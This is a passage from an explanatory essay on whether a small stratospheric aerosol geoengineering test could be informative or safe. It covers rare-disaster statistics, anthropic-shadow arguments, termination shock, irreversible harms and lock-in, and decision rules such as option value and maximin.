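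The comparison with vaccine trials also leaves out their large samples and control groups. Giving a vaccine to one person shows very little about whether it works or how often it causes harm. Developers learn that from tens of thousands of volunteers, half of whom typically receive a placebo. Even if engineers could seal off one piece of the atmosphere, they would need many such pieces to run a comparable trial.

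### The planet as its own control

Doctors sometimes test a drug on a single patient with a chronic illness by giving the drug and a placebo in random order, each for a few weeks at a time. The on-and-off schedule that MacMynowski and colleagues proposed would test geoengineering on the Earth in the same way, with the "off" years as the control for the "on" years.

Switching geoengineering on and off and comparing the two periods suits effects that appear and wear off quickly. A slow change in ocean currents would continue through both periods, so the comparison would not reveal it.

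The test would also have very few repeats. Suppose the operators divided a ten-year test into five two-year blocks and chose two of them at random for injection. There are ten ways to choose, so the two treated blocks would be the coolest by luck alone one time in ten. A twenty-year test would have ten blocks and 252 ways to choose five of them, so the chance that the five treated blocks would be the coolest by luck would fall to 0.4%. Analysts could draw stronger conclusions from a short test if they assumed they knew how much the climate varies by itself, but they would have to get that estimate from past records or models.

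Fingerprinting, which identifies a cause by the pattern of its effects, is another substitute for a control. Greenhouse gases warm the surface and cool the stratosphere, while sulphate aerosols cool the surface and warm the lower stratosphere in the tropics. Little else would produce the aerosol pattern except a large volcanic eruption, which observers would notice. *Detection of the Temperature Responses to Stratospheric Sulphate Aerosol Geoengineering* (Lo, 2017) found that the intervention was easier to detect in its first ten years using temperatures at several heights than using surface temperatures alone. At the surface, detection within a decade was most likely for the whole globe, followed by the northern hemisphere.

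Lo used the output of one climate model to represent the real world and took the expected pattern from another. This was a sensible check on whether the method would still work with an imperfect model, but it could not show what would happen if all the models shared the same mistake.

Supporters of testing can also point out that geologists and astronomers learn a great deal without controlled experiments. Geologists are confident that an asteroid hit the Earth 65 million years ago, even though they have no second Earth that it missed for comparison. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) puts the asteroid's size at 10 to 20 km and describes the case for an impact as growing stronger almost continuously since 1980. The evidence includes a buried crater and a thin layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in rocks around the world. The crater and the iridium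 are very hard to explain together without an impact.

Climate scientists have only one Earth to study, whereas astronomers, who cannot rerun the life of a star, can compare millions of stars of different ages. Geologists also have only one Earth, but they can identify a single cause when its effects are enormous and leave distinctive traces. A cautious geoengineering test would have small effects, and most of its possible harms, such as a drought or a poor harvest, also happen without it, so they would be hard to attribute to the test.

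### What ten quiet years would prove

The lack of replication matters most for rare disasters. Suppose an intervention has the same chance p of causing a disaster each year, independently of what happened in other years. The chance of N years without a disaster is (1 − p)ᴺ. If a test passes without one, we can exclude at 95% confidence any p that would have made such a lucky run less than 5% likely. The largest risk we cannot exclude is therefore

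p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

After ten years without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual risk is about 26%, so the record would still be consistent with a disaster every four years on average. After a hundred such years, the limit is about 3%. Showing that the risk was below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a disaster.

The next table shows how often a dangerous intervention would pass a ten-year test.

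| Annual risk of disaster | Chance that a ten-year test sees none | Chance of at least one in fifty years of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | 39% |
| 5% | 60% | 92% |
| 10% | 35% | over 99% |

An intervention with a 5% annual risk of disaster would probably pass the test but almost certainly cause a disaster within fifty years. The table also assumes that everyone would know what caused it. If a monsoon fails naturally once in twenty years and the aerosols double that rate, a ten-year test has a 35% chance of seeing no failure, compared with 60% if the aerosols have no effect. Neither a failed monsoon nor ten good ones would therefore establish whether the aerosols had changed the risk.

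A vaccine trial is much more informative than a test on a single planet because it observes many people at once. If none of 30,000 vaccinated volunteers has a certain severe reaction, the developers can exclude a rate above about one in 10,000. There is only one Earth to observe, so excluding an annual risk of one in 10,000 in the same way would take about 30,000 years.

Scientists could watch for early signs of trouble during a test, such as fresher surface water in the North Atlantic, much as engineers measure strain in a bridge's steel to calculate how much more it can bear. This could reveal far more than counting disasters. But it works only for dangers whose mechanism someone already understands, and supporters of a large test want one partly to find dangers nobody has thought of.

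### Larger doses and a warmer world

A small dose is a good guide to a large one if the response is linear, meaning that eight times the forcing produces eight times the effect. In simulations by MacMynowski and colleagues, the response was roughly linear for global averages but less reliably so for individual places. Between a forcing of 1.2 W/m² and one four times as large, the temperature response per W/m² agreed to within 25% over more than 68% of the Earth's surface and nearly 80% of the land. Rainfall was less linear, and local departures from linearity were most noticeable at small forcings. Even the weaker of these two forcings was three times as strong as the decade-long test the researchers proposed.

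Some effects may also have a threshold. If a wind pattern shifted only when the forcing passed 2 W/m², a test at 0.5 W/m² would not reveal the shift, however long the test lasted. A model that lacks the relevant process would show a linear response, so that response would not rule out a threshold in the real climate.

Increasing the dose gradually would reveal such a threshold, but only by crossing it. If the forcing rose by 0.4 W/m² a decade and the change took twenty years to detect, the operators would be 0.8 W/m² past the threshold before they knew. They would still be better off than if they had started at full strength.

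The result of a test might also not hold in a warmer world. MacMynowski and colleagues simulated a pre-industrial climate, but a real test would take place in one about 1.5°C warmer, and full deployment might come after further warming. A warmer climate could respond differently to the cooling because air holds about 7% more water vapour per degree of warming and there would be less snow and sea ice.

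The ocean is the clearest example. In simulations by Pflüger and colleagues, injecting aerosols early partly preserved the sinking of water in the North Atlantic, but injecting them late failed to restart it because the ocean had changed by then, even though the physics was the same. A successful test in the 2030s would therefore be weak evidence that the method could work as a rescue half a century later.

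### Whether Earth's long survival is reassuring

The Earth has been habitable for three or four billion years, despite asteroid impacts and eruptions far larger than Pinatubo. This history might seem to substitute for the missing repeat experiments and to show that the climate is robust enough to absorb a small, deliberate change in sunlight.

Tyrrell's paper *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* gives a reason for caution. While Earth has been habitable, the Sun has brightened by about 30%, enough to sterilise the planet if nothing had counteracted it. The climate could also have fallen into a deep freeze in as little as a million years. Tyrrell simulated thousands of planets with randomly chosen climate feedbacks and checked which stayed habitable for three billion years. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, a planet that stayed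 habitable in one run had only a 39% chance of doing so in the next. Tyrrell concluded that both luck and stabilising mechanisms played a role, although another scientist, Waltham, was more reserved about the results.

How much of Earth's lasting habitability was luck is an old question. According to the Gaia hypothesis, life helps to produce planet-wide features that keep the Earth habitable. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* gives the standard objection, that natural selection has no obvious way to favour genes just because they keep the whole planet habitable. On this view, any helpful effect of life on the climate is a lucky by-product, and there is less reason to expect life to stabilise the climate after a new disturbance.

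Nobody could be alive to study the record of a planet whose climate had failed. *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability* suggests that we should expect Earth to be "typical of the subset of planets that possess intelligent observers", which may be very different from typical planets. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that Earth's survival therefore gives a false sense of security, and used its formation date as evidence instead. If cosmic disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a disaster arrived. Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and from this they calculated that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

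Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to asteroids and supervolcanoes. Suppose an eruption has a chance p of occurring in each period, and life survives each eruption with probability q. On planets that still have life, the expected frequency of past eruptions is

pq/(1 − p + pq)

If the chance of an eruption in a given period is p = 0.5 and the chance of surviving one is q = 0.1, survivors would see eruptions in one period out of eleven, although the real chance is one in two. They would apparently underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

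Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this inference is mistaken. A planet with p = 0.5 would indeed show its survivors too few eruptions, but it would hardly ever have survivors. Life would last eleven periods there about 0.14% of the time, compared with 39% on a planet where p really was 1/11. Survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels the supposed bias. The chance of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is proportional to

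pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The factor qᵏ does not depend on p, so the value of p that best fits the record is still k/n, the observed frequency.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history. The Martian would exist whatever the Earth's volcanoes did, so no selection effect applies, and the Martian can estimate the risk from the observed frequency. A human with the same geological record has essentially the same evidence and should reach the same estimate. Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute the step concerning whether a person's own existence is evidence about how many people there are. But the argument is persuasive, and it means that the Earth's history is good evidence that natural catastrophes capable of ending all life are rare.

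This is only slightly reassuring about geoengineering. Judging by past eruptions, a few years of slightly dimmer sunlight would be very unlikely to sterilise the planet, but few opponents of testing claim that it would. They worry about harvests and monsoons. A planet can stay habitable through a catastrophe, as Earth did after the impact that wiped out most dinosaurs. The geological record also contains no maintained aerosol layer above a rapidly warming industrial world. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not generally apply to disasters caused by new technologies, or to natural ones that leave the planet habitable.

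### The experiment already under way

Many supporters of testing reply that humanity is already experimenting on its only planet. In 1957 the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess described the burning of fossil fuels as a large-scale geophysical experiment that could not have happened before and could not be repeated. This experiment has no control, and nobody asked the people exposed to it for their consent. The philosopher Singer (2023) writes that the battle to leave nature alone "was lost decades ago".

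While emissions continue, people face an unfamiliar climate with or without a geoengineering test, so refusing to test would not keep them safe from experiments. A modest aerosol layer might return temperatures to a range that scientists know better. These points are a good answer to anyone who opposes a test because they think the atmosphere should remain untouched.

Emitting carbon dioxide is already an uncontrolled experiment, but that does not justify a second one with aerosols unless the second is likely to reduce the harm done by the first, which is what the test is meant to determine. Aerosols would not simply undo the effects of carbon dioxide, so the two together would produce a combination of effects that nobody has observed.

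The greenhouse experiment also shows how slowly people learn from a planet without a control. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not conclude until 1995, almost forty years after Revelle and Suess's paper, that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. The forcing from carbon dioxide alone has since passed 2 W/m², but changes in regional rainfall are still hard to attribute.

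Adding aerosols would make that experiment harder to interpret. Scientists estimate the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide partly from the warming observed so far. One of the main difficulties is that sulphur pollution has hidden an uncertain amount of that warming. A deliberate aerosol layer would hide more, although its operators would know how much sulphur they had released.

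## What could not be undone if a test went wrong

Stopping a geoengineering test on our only planet would not undo everything it had done, which makes such a test more worrying. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that scientists could study a small global deployment knowing that they could safely turn it off if they discovered unacceptable effects. This is probably true of the cooling itself.

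The operators can stop the intervention in a day by grounding the aircraft. To reverse its physical effect, they have to wait for the particles to fall out and the climate to return to roughly where it would have been. Even then, repairing the harm may be impossible. If the monsoon failed during a test and a family sold its land to buy food, the family would not get the land back when good rain came the following year.

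### How long each method's effect lasts

Methods of intervening in the climate differ enormously in how long their effects would outlast the decision to stop.

| Method | How long the effect would last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marine cloud brightening | days | rain and settling remove the salt |
| Stratospheric aerosol injection | one to two years | no rain falls at that height, so droplets leave slowly |
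| Ocean fertilisation | decades to centuries in deep water | rotting plankton use up oxygen in water that rarely reaches the surface |
| Adding alkaline minerals to the sea | many thousands of years, but increasingly diluted | only slow geological processes remove them |
| Releasing organisms that spread | perhaps for ever | they reproduce |

The fraction of stratospheric aerosols still aloft after time t is roughly e^(−t/τ), where τ is about a year. By Parker and Irvine's figures, 98% would remain after a week, 92% after a month, and half after eight months. The formula gives about 14% after two years.

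Releases of living things are the hardest to undo. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles in sugar cane. The toads have since spread across much of northern Australia, and nobody knows how to get rid of them. Plankton engineered to absorb more carbon might be just as permanent, even if the first release were small.

A short-lived effect is an advantage in a test but a drawback in a system people depend on. If the world relied on cloud brightening, the planet could warm substantially within weeks after the ships stopped spraying. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) point out in *Double Catastrophe* that space sunshades don't have this problem, because nobody has to keep replenishing them. But a sunshade that keeps working by itself is also harder to remove.

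Governments might try to speed up the reversal. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, discuss two ways to do this, which they call counter-geoengineering. One would add a warming influence to offset the cooling, and the other would neutralise the particles. They think the ability to do this might deter a country from acting alone, but could also be politically destabilising. Adding a warming influence would leave the sulphur and its effects on ozone in place, and would be a second untested intervention.

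### How termination shock works

Suppose aerosols have offset a greenhouse gas forcing of F watts per square metre for several decades. The gases are still in the air, so when the flights stop and the aerosol layer thins over a year or two, the Earth begins to absorb F more watts per square metre. The land and the top of the ocean warm first, because they hold much less heat than the deep ocean.

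Parker and Irvine rely on simulations of an abrupt change in forcing, in which about a quarter of the eventual warming arrives within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. The eventual warming is about 0.75°C per W/m², so a reasonable figure for the first few decades is 60% of that, or 0.45°C per W/m². The warming that returns in that time is therefore about

ΔT = 0.45 × F

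The last two columns of the table compare this warming with the current rate of 0.23°C a decade, and show how long a gradual phase-out would take if it added no more than 0.2°C a decade.

| Forcing that ends | Warming that returns | Years of warming at today's rate | Length of a gradual phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 W/m² (a decade-long test) | about 0.2°C | 8 | 9 years |
| 1 W/m² | about 0.45°C | 20 | 23 years |
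| 4 W/m² (offsetting a doubling of CO₂) | about 1.8°C | 78 | 90 years |

If the full deployment stopped, about 1.5°C of warming would return in the first decade. The warming already under way would bring the total to about 1.7°C in ten years, more than seven times the current rate. Baum and colleagues cite simulations with a faster rise of around 2°C a decade.

The test's 0.2°C of cooling is a slight overestimate, because ten years of weak forcing would not cool the planet by that much. In Reflective's *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption*, a deployment that had cooled the Earth by 0.5°C after ten years and then stopped would lose about 0.2°C of that cooling in two years. In the same proportion, a test that had cooled the planet by 0.2°C would lose about 0.08°C in two years, which is less than the global temperature often changes from one year to the next.

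According to Parker and Irvine, an interruption causes a shock only if the cooling is substantial, ends suddenly and stays off for many months or longer. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* reports a simulation in which stopping a large deployment for one year reduced its cooling by 20%, and the cooling soon recovered.

"Substantial" has no agreed threshold, but Parker and Irvine suggest a few tenths of a degree. They calculate that if 0.2°C of extra warming in a decade is the most people should accept, the cooling must stay below about 0.4°C, because roughly half of the warming it offset would return within ten years. The test in the table is well below this limit. If the climate were twice as sensitive as expected, the test would cool the planet twice as much and reach the limit, but its operators would probably notice the extra cooling before then.

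When aerosol cooling ends, the temperature rises quickly towards the level it would have reached without the aerosols. This termination shock can do damage that a slower rise to the same level would not. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* mentions that it might trigger a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation and the release of carbon from permafrost. Neither would reverse if the aerosol flights resumed a few years later.

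### What sudden changes would do to species

Plants and animals can survive a change in climate by moving to places that still suit them. Ecologists estimate how fast they would have to move by dividing the rate of warming by the rate at which temperature changes across the landscape. If a region warms by 0.03°C a year and is 0.01°C cooler for each kilometre travelled towards the pole, its species need to move 3 km a year to stay at the same temperature. On a mountainside they need to move much less, because a short climb takes them to cooler ground.

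One group applied this measure to simulations from four climate models. In these simulations, the world releases 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from 2020 and stops abruptly in 2070, while greenhouse gas emissions follow a middling path. After the stop, the median speed needed is about 10 km a year on land and 13 km a year in the ocean. In the parts of the tropical ocean with the most species, it exceeds 38 km a year. Recent warming has shifted the ranges of the animals studied by an average of 1.7 km a year.

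*Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, a commentary by one of the researchers, says that species would have to move almost three times as fast as they would without any geoengineering, and that this would probably drive many of them to extinction, which is irreversible.

The simulated programme used two and a half times as much sulphur dioxide each year as the climate-response test that Keith, Duren and MacMartin described, and lasted fifty years instead of ten. Ending the test would bring back far less warming than ending the programme, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen to species after the test.

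The start of the simulation is more relevant to a test. Starting at full strength in the first year produced El Niño-like conditions in the tropical Pacific, which the commentary warns could bring drought and widespread forest fires to the Amazon and Southeast Asia. A burned rainforest can take many decades to grow back, if it grows back at all. The sudden cooling also reversed the direction in which species needed to move. Many are already moving towards the poles, so they would have to turn back, then turn round again when warming resumed.

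A test could avoid much of this by starting gradually, but the on-and-off schedule that makes its results easier to interpret requires repeated sudden changes. Nobody seems to have worked out how large those changes could be before they caused lasting damage to forests or wildlife. According to the commentary, not all solar geoengineering would be bad for biodiversity, and cooling could help coral reefs and other ecosystems threatened by heat.

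### Whether spare aircraft would prevent a shock

Parker and Irvine accept that a termination shock would be terrible, but they think it would be fairly easy to prevent. Because the particles would linger and the ocean would warm slowly, the world would have several months to resume the flights before temperatures rose much. To stop the flights, a terrorist attack would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, and even then anyone with a spare fleet could take over.

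They also think that almost any surviving economy could afford to restart the programme. They calculate that, even with $50 billion allowed for new equipment, the world's output would have to fall by more than 90% before restarting cost more than 1% of what the twenty largest economies still produced. By comparison, the Second World War reduced output in Europe by 21%, and the Great Depression by 8%. China or the United States could pay for the whole programme after losing 70% of its economy.

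People might also choose to end the cooling, for example after a revolution or a series of droughts. Parker and Irvine compare these people to opponents of a nuclear power station, who want it closed safely, without a meltdown. Anyone who did want a sudden stop would have to impose it on every country able to continue the injections.

McKinnon argues in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* that all this is far too optimistic about politics. For decades or even centuries, governments would have to maintain spare equipment and trust each other to use it. A country with its own spare fleet could also control the world's temperature if the main programme failed, which would give it a reason to sabotage that programme and its rivals a reason to build fleets too. McKinnon adds that governments have long been able to afford action on climate change without taking it, so showing that they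 could pay for a restart doesn't show that they would.

Tang and Kemp (2021) support this last point in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. One estimate put the benefit of three billion extra vaccine doses at $17.4 trillion and the cost at no more than $120 billion, yet production remained far too low.

The vaccine example shows that governments may not cooperate even when the benefits are more than a hundred times the cost. But restarting an aerosol layer would require less cooperation than vaccinating the world, because one capable country could do it alone and would benefit from doing so. Parker and Irvine therefore seem right that an earthquake, a recession or a regional war would be unlikely to cause a lasting shock. Their argument is weaker for a disaster that disabled every capable country at once, and they acknowledge that few policies could prevent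 a shock in that case.

### A second disaster

Baum and colleagues examined that case in detail. In their scenario, aerosols have held the temperature steady for a long time while greenhouse gases have kept building up. A pandemic or nuclear war then kills much of the world's population and leaves nobody able to fly the aircraft. Within a few years, the survivors face rapid warming as well.

Most of the survivors would probably live in isolated farming areas. As their fuel and fertiliser ran out, they would have to farm by hand, as people did for most of history, but the rapid warming would make this much harder. A few hot days when crops are flowering can ruin a harvest, and a crop that suited a district one year might not suit it a few years later. The scientists who could have forecast the changes might be dead, and there might be no trade to supply different seeds. Baum and colleagues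 conclude that they cannot rule out human extinction, though they describe their analysis as exploratory.

The outcome also depends on who runs the programme. If one country or a small group ran it, a local collapse could stop the flights, but the rest of the world would still be able to restart them and then phase them out slowly. A programme run by a broad coalition would be much harder to interrupt, so it would probably mask more warming over time. Only a disaster large enough to disable the whole coalition would stop it, but that would be the worst failure because more warming would have been masked.

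Parker and Irvine reply that a global catastrophe would also disrupt farming and medicine, and that solar geoengineering is not unusual in this respect. This is a fair point, but it offers little reassurance, because an aerosol layer would be one more thing that survivors needed.

The danger grows with the programme's length and the amount of warming it masks. Tang and Kemp cite a model in which the risk of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year. At that rate, the chance of war is about 9% during a ten-year test and 60% during a century of deployment. If war interrupted the test, survivors would face an extra 0.2°C of warming, which would hardly matter compared with the war itself. Interrupting the full deployment would add about 1.8°C, perhaps after severe cooling caused by smoke from burning cities.

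### Four routes to global catastrophe

Tang and Kemp looked more broadly at how aerosols might contribute to a global catastrophe, which they define as the loss of 10–25% of the world's population along with serious disruption to a system that people depend on worldwide. They describe four routes:

- The aerosols might cause an ecological disaster directly. None of the known effects seemed remotely capable of this, but Tang and Kemp could not rule out an unforeseen tipping point.
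- Aerosols might make another disaster worse. A solar storm like the one in 1859 could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics for months, and so ground the injection fleet when governments were already overwhelmed. Estimates of the chance of such a storm in a given decade range from about 0.5% to 20%.
- Many smaller stresses might combine. Changes in rainfall could affect harvests and the spread of disease, for example, and higher food prices could then cause unrest.
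- A danger might lie dormant until another shock released it. Tang and Kemp call this latent risk. The main example is termination shock, and they consider it the most serious of the four.

They conclude that the risks would be "negligible" if countries used only a little aerosol and coordinated well, though they call this scenario optimistic. They think governments are more likely to turn to aerosols when warming is extreme and cooperation has broken down, and that they would then use a lot. Their analysis is therefore a much stronger argument against heavy reliance on aerosols than against a limited test.

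An internationally agreed test at 0.4 W/m² would fit the optimistic scenario fairly well. But Tang and Kemp were assessing the risk of a global catastrophe, so a "negligible" risk does not mean the test would be harmless. A famine that killed a million people would be about a thousand times too small to meet their definition.

Conflict between states is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't require much cooling. In *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, Halstead (2018) considers termination shock overstated and is more concerned about security. In *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk*, a forum post about the paper, Halstead explains that victims of bad weather would be angry whether or not the aerosols had caused it. A test could provoke the same anger, especially since nobody could quickly prove what had caused a particular drought.

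Participants in a 2023 Cambridge workshop also saw conflict as one of the main ways solar geoengineering might lead to catastrophe, along with termination shock and severe climate impacts. Futerman and Beard conclude in *Report of a workshop on Managing the contribution of Solar Radiation Modification* that political and social systems would matter as much as physical ones. They call for research on the worst plausible consequences of termination, including how people might adapt.

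### What volcanoes can rule out

Halstead gives less weight than Tang and Kemp to the possibility of an unknown ecological disaster. Volcanoes such as Pinatubo have put sulphur into the stratosphere many times without sending the climate out of control. Industrial pollution has also had a large cooling effect lower in the atmosphere. In the forum post, Halstead argues that uncertainty about the effects of carbon dioxide is more dangerous than uncertainty about aerosols, so aerosols would act as insurance.

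A commenter on the post objected that researchers should already have built the evidence from volcanoes into their models. The commenter argued that if the models may be wrong, the assumption that eruptions are a good guide to deliberate injection may be wrong too. Tang and Kemp similarly argue that engineers would be trying to reproduce the cooling from an eruption, not the eruption itself, and might use quite different particles. They add that engineers would be acting on ecosystems already changed by warming and other human pressures.

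The Sarychev eruption released as much sulphur dioxide as the proposed climate-response test would in one year, and Pinatubo released as much as the test would in ten. The world coped with both, so a test with ordinary sulphur is unlikely to cause an ecological disaster of a completely unfamiliar kind. The eruptions are much weaker evidence about a far thicker layer that lasts for a century, and they provide almost no evidence about the chemistry of silica or other manufactured particles.

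Halstead also says the method is controllable because the climate responds within weeks, so operators could react if something strange began to happen. This overstates their control when the aerosol itself is the problem. They could stop adding to the layer at once, but half of it would remain for eight months, long enough to affect the next monsoon.

### Ozone and harvests

Damage to the ozone layer can reverse and still leave lasting harm. The stratosphere constantly makes new ozone, so much of the lost ozone would be replaced within a few years of the droplets falling out. In the meantime, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause some additional skin cancers, many of which would not appear until decades later.

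Studies disagree about how much ozone aerosols would destroy. Baum and colleagues expected long-term use to deplete ozone and raise rates of skin cancer. Tang and Kemp note that some later work found that commonly proposed materials could be harmless to ozone or even increase it, but that a poor choice of particle could cause large losses. A short test with a familiar material would limit the damage but not eliminate it.

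Harvests are a more immediate concern. Some models predict higher yields, because crops would benefit from extra carbon dioxide without as much heat. One study found that maize yields in China might rise, while another found that groundnut yields in India might fall. Tang and Kemp warn that even a small change in the supply of a staple crop can change its price disproportionately, and sometimes lead to violence where governments are weak.

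By the time anyone can respond to a failed harvest, the crop is already lost. Governments can compensate farmers and import grain, and with enough money and planning they can prevent a famine. But hunger early in life may permanently harm a child's growth and learning, even if the rain returns the following year. A test could cause these harms even if it masked only a little warming. They could occur in its first year, particularly if the test began suddenly and cooled the land faster than the sea.

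### How a test could become permanent

An intervention becomes locked in when stopping it seems worse than continuing, even to people who wish it had never begun. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that their safeguards would make this more likely. If many countries could maintain the aerosols, no single country could cause a shock by withdrawing, but a poor country harmed by the aerosols could not end them without persuading the most powerful states to stop. The spare fleets that protected against an interruption would also make it easier for a government to start injecting aerosols without permission.

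After a ten-year test, the physical pressure to continue would be modest. If the test ended abruptly, the returning 0.2°C would add to ordinary warming of about 0.23°C a decade, so the following decade would warm almost twice as fast as usual. A government that had cancelled the programme might be blamed for every heatwave, while one that renewed it could claim to be preventing them. Aircraft, airfields and trained crews would also be ready for more work. Tang and Kemp suggest that fossil-fuel companies might even press for a thicker layer to slow the move away from their products.

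If an apparently successful test persuaded governments to delay their emission cuts, the extra carbon dioxide would remain after the aerosols had gone. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every trillion tonnes causes about 0.45°C of warming. A ten-year delay would therefore add 400 billion tonnes and warm the planet by about 0.2°C for centuries, as much as the test itself had cooled it for a few years. A much smaller response is more likely, but even a one-year delay would add about 0.02°C of warming that would persist after the flights stopped.

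A test with a firm end date could therefore cause lost harvests, some cancers, ecological damage from sudden changes, and political conflict. A large termination shock, and a second disaster severe enough to threaten civilisation, would require the world to depend much more heavily on the aerosol. That dependence could develop gradually, though, if each successful decade became a reason to add more.

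If the forcing grew by 0.4 W/m² a decade, as in the gradual deployment considered earlier, observers would need about 22 years to measure the response of global temperature to within 50%. By then the aerosols would be offsetting about 0.4°C of warming, Parker and Irvine's approximate limit for stopping safely. By the time observers had measured the effect on Indian rainfall to the same precision, the aerosols would be offsetting more than 0.8°C, and phasing them out at 0.2°C a decade would take another four decades.

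## How to decide when a test might be irreversible

If stopping a test would not undo all its effects, a government needs a way to decide whether the information is worth the risk. Economists studied a similar problem when they asked how to judge projects that would permanently destroy wild land. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry both showed in 1974 that the usual comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out the value of being able to choose later.

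### The value of keeping a choice open

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Suppose keeping the forest is equally likely to be worth 320 or 60, depending on how valuable its plants prove. Deciding today to keep it for ever is then worth 190 on average. If the owner waits to find out, clearing the forest at that point would be worth 140. Waiting is worth 230 on average, because the owner would keep the forest if its plants proved valuable and clear it if they didn't. The extra 40 is the option value. Clearing the forest at once is therefore worthwhile only if the owner expects to make more than 230 from it, not just more than 190.

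Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated the value of being able to wait before developing a mountainside in Mexico where a perennial wild relative of maize grew. Using partly hypothetical figures, they found that the ability to wait was worth $328 million, even though the expected future benefit of developing the land was four times that of preserving it.

This seems to favour postponing a planetary test only if the information will arrive during the wait. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) also considers cases where only the irreversible action provides the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. The possibility of learning then strengthens the case for some drilling.

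Fisher and Hanemann thought such cases were uncommon in environmental policy, because separate research can usually answer the question. Such research can answer questions about particle chemistry and how droplets merge in a fresh plume, but not about how the climate responds to a sustained aerosol layer.

The amount of action needed to learn something useful also matters. An oil company may learn most of what it wants to know about a field from a few wells. But a climate test at a tenth of the strength would have to run a hundred times as long to reach the same accuracy. A small climate test is therefore much less useful than an exploratory well, which strengthens the case for waiting while instruments and models improve.

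### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. An intervention has a probability of 0.8 of succeeding, which would be worth 10, and a probability of 0.2 of failing, which would cost 60. Both are measured against not intervening. Using it untested is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4

on average, so the government should leave it alone, which is worth 0.

A perfect and harmless test would let the government go ahead only if the intervention worked, which would raise the average to 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the test missed half of all failures, the government would also go ahead in those cases, and the average would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 2.

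Now suppose the test itself has a probability q of causing a permanent loss of 1,000. If V is the value of the same test without that risk, testing is worthwhile when (1 − q)V is greater than 1,000q, or

q < V/(1,000 + V)

| Share of failures the test misses | Value of the test if harmless | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 0.8% |
| 35% | 3.8 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.08% |
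| two-thirds or more | 0 | none |

The 35% and 60% figures, worked out earlier, are the chances that a ten-year test would pass without a disaster if the annual risk were 10% or 5%. If the annual risk were 1%, that chance would be 90%. The government would then be no better off relying on a successful test than doing nothing, even if the test were completely safe.

Nobody knows any of the numbers a real decision would require. The 0.8 chance of success cannot come from experience, because nobody has tried the intervention. If it were 0.75 instead, the test that misses half of failures would be worth nothing. The gain of 10 depends on how much warming remains after emission cuts. The loss of 60 depends on which harvests fail and how well governments respond. An average also hides the possibility that some countries receive most of the gain and others most of the loss.

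The loss of 1,000 is even harder to estimate, because people disagree about what it should include. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) distinguishes losing flexibility, which option value can measure, from losing something irreplaceable, such as a species. Someone who thinks of extinction in the second way may refuse to put it on the same scale as a gain of 10. If the loss were 10,000 instead, the acceptable values of q would be about ten times smaller.

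There is no record of similar tests to estimate q from. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on judging warnings of disaster, points out that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that people still have to use them when they cannot avoid a choice. The calculation can at least show which disagreements about q would change the decision. Two people who put q at 0.01% and 0.05% can both support a test that misses half of failures, but someone who puts it at 1% should oppose even one that misses none.

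### Choosing by the worst case

Another approach, the maximin rule, does not use probabilities. A government following it chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

The maximin rule can be far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of a choice between one option worth 7 or 6 and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

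The encyclopedia also describes a case by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that resembles solar geoengineering. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding an iron compound would save it. The compound would certainly harm animals that drink the water. Hansson gives the lake's death a value of −12 and the harm to animals −5.

| | Only iron would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake would die anyway |
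|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome, −12, is better than the worst outcome of adding iron, −17. A related rule, minimax regret, is based on how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in the same situation. Adding iron could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule favours adding iron.

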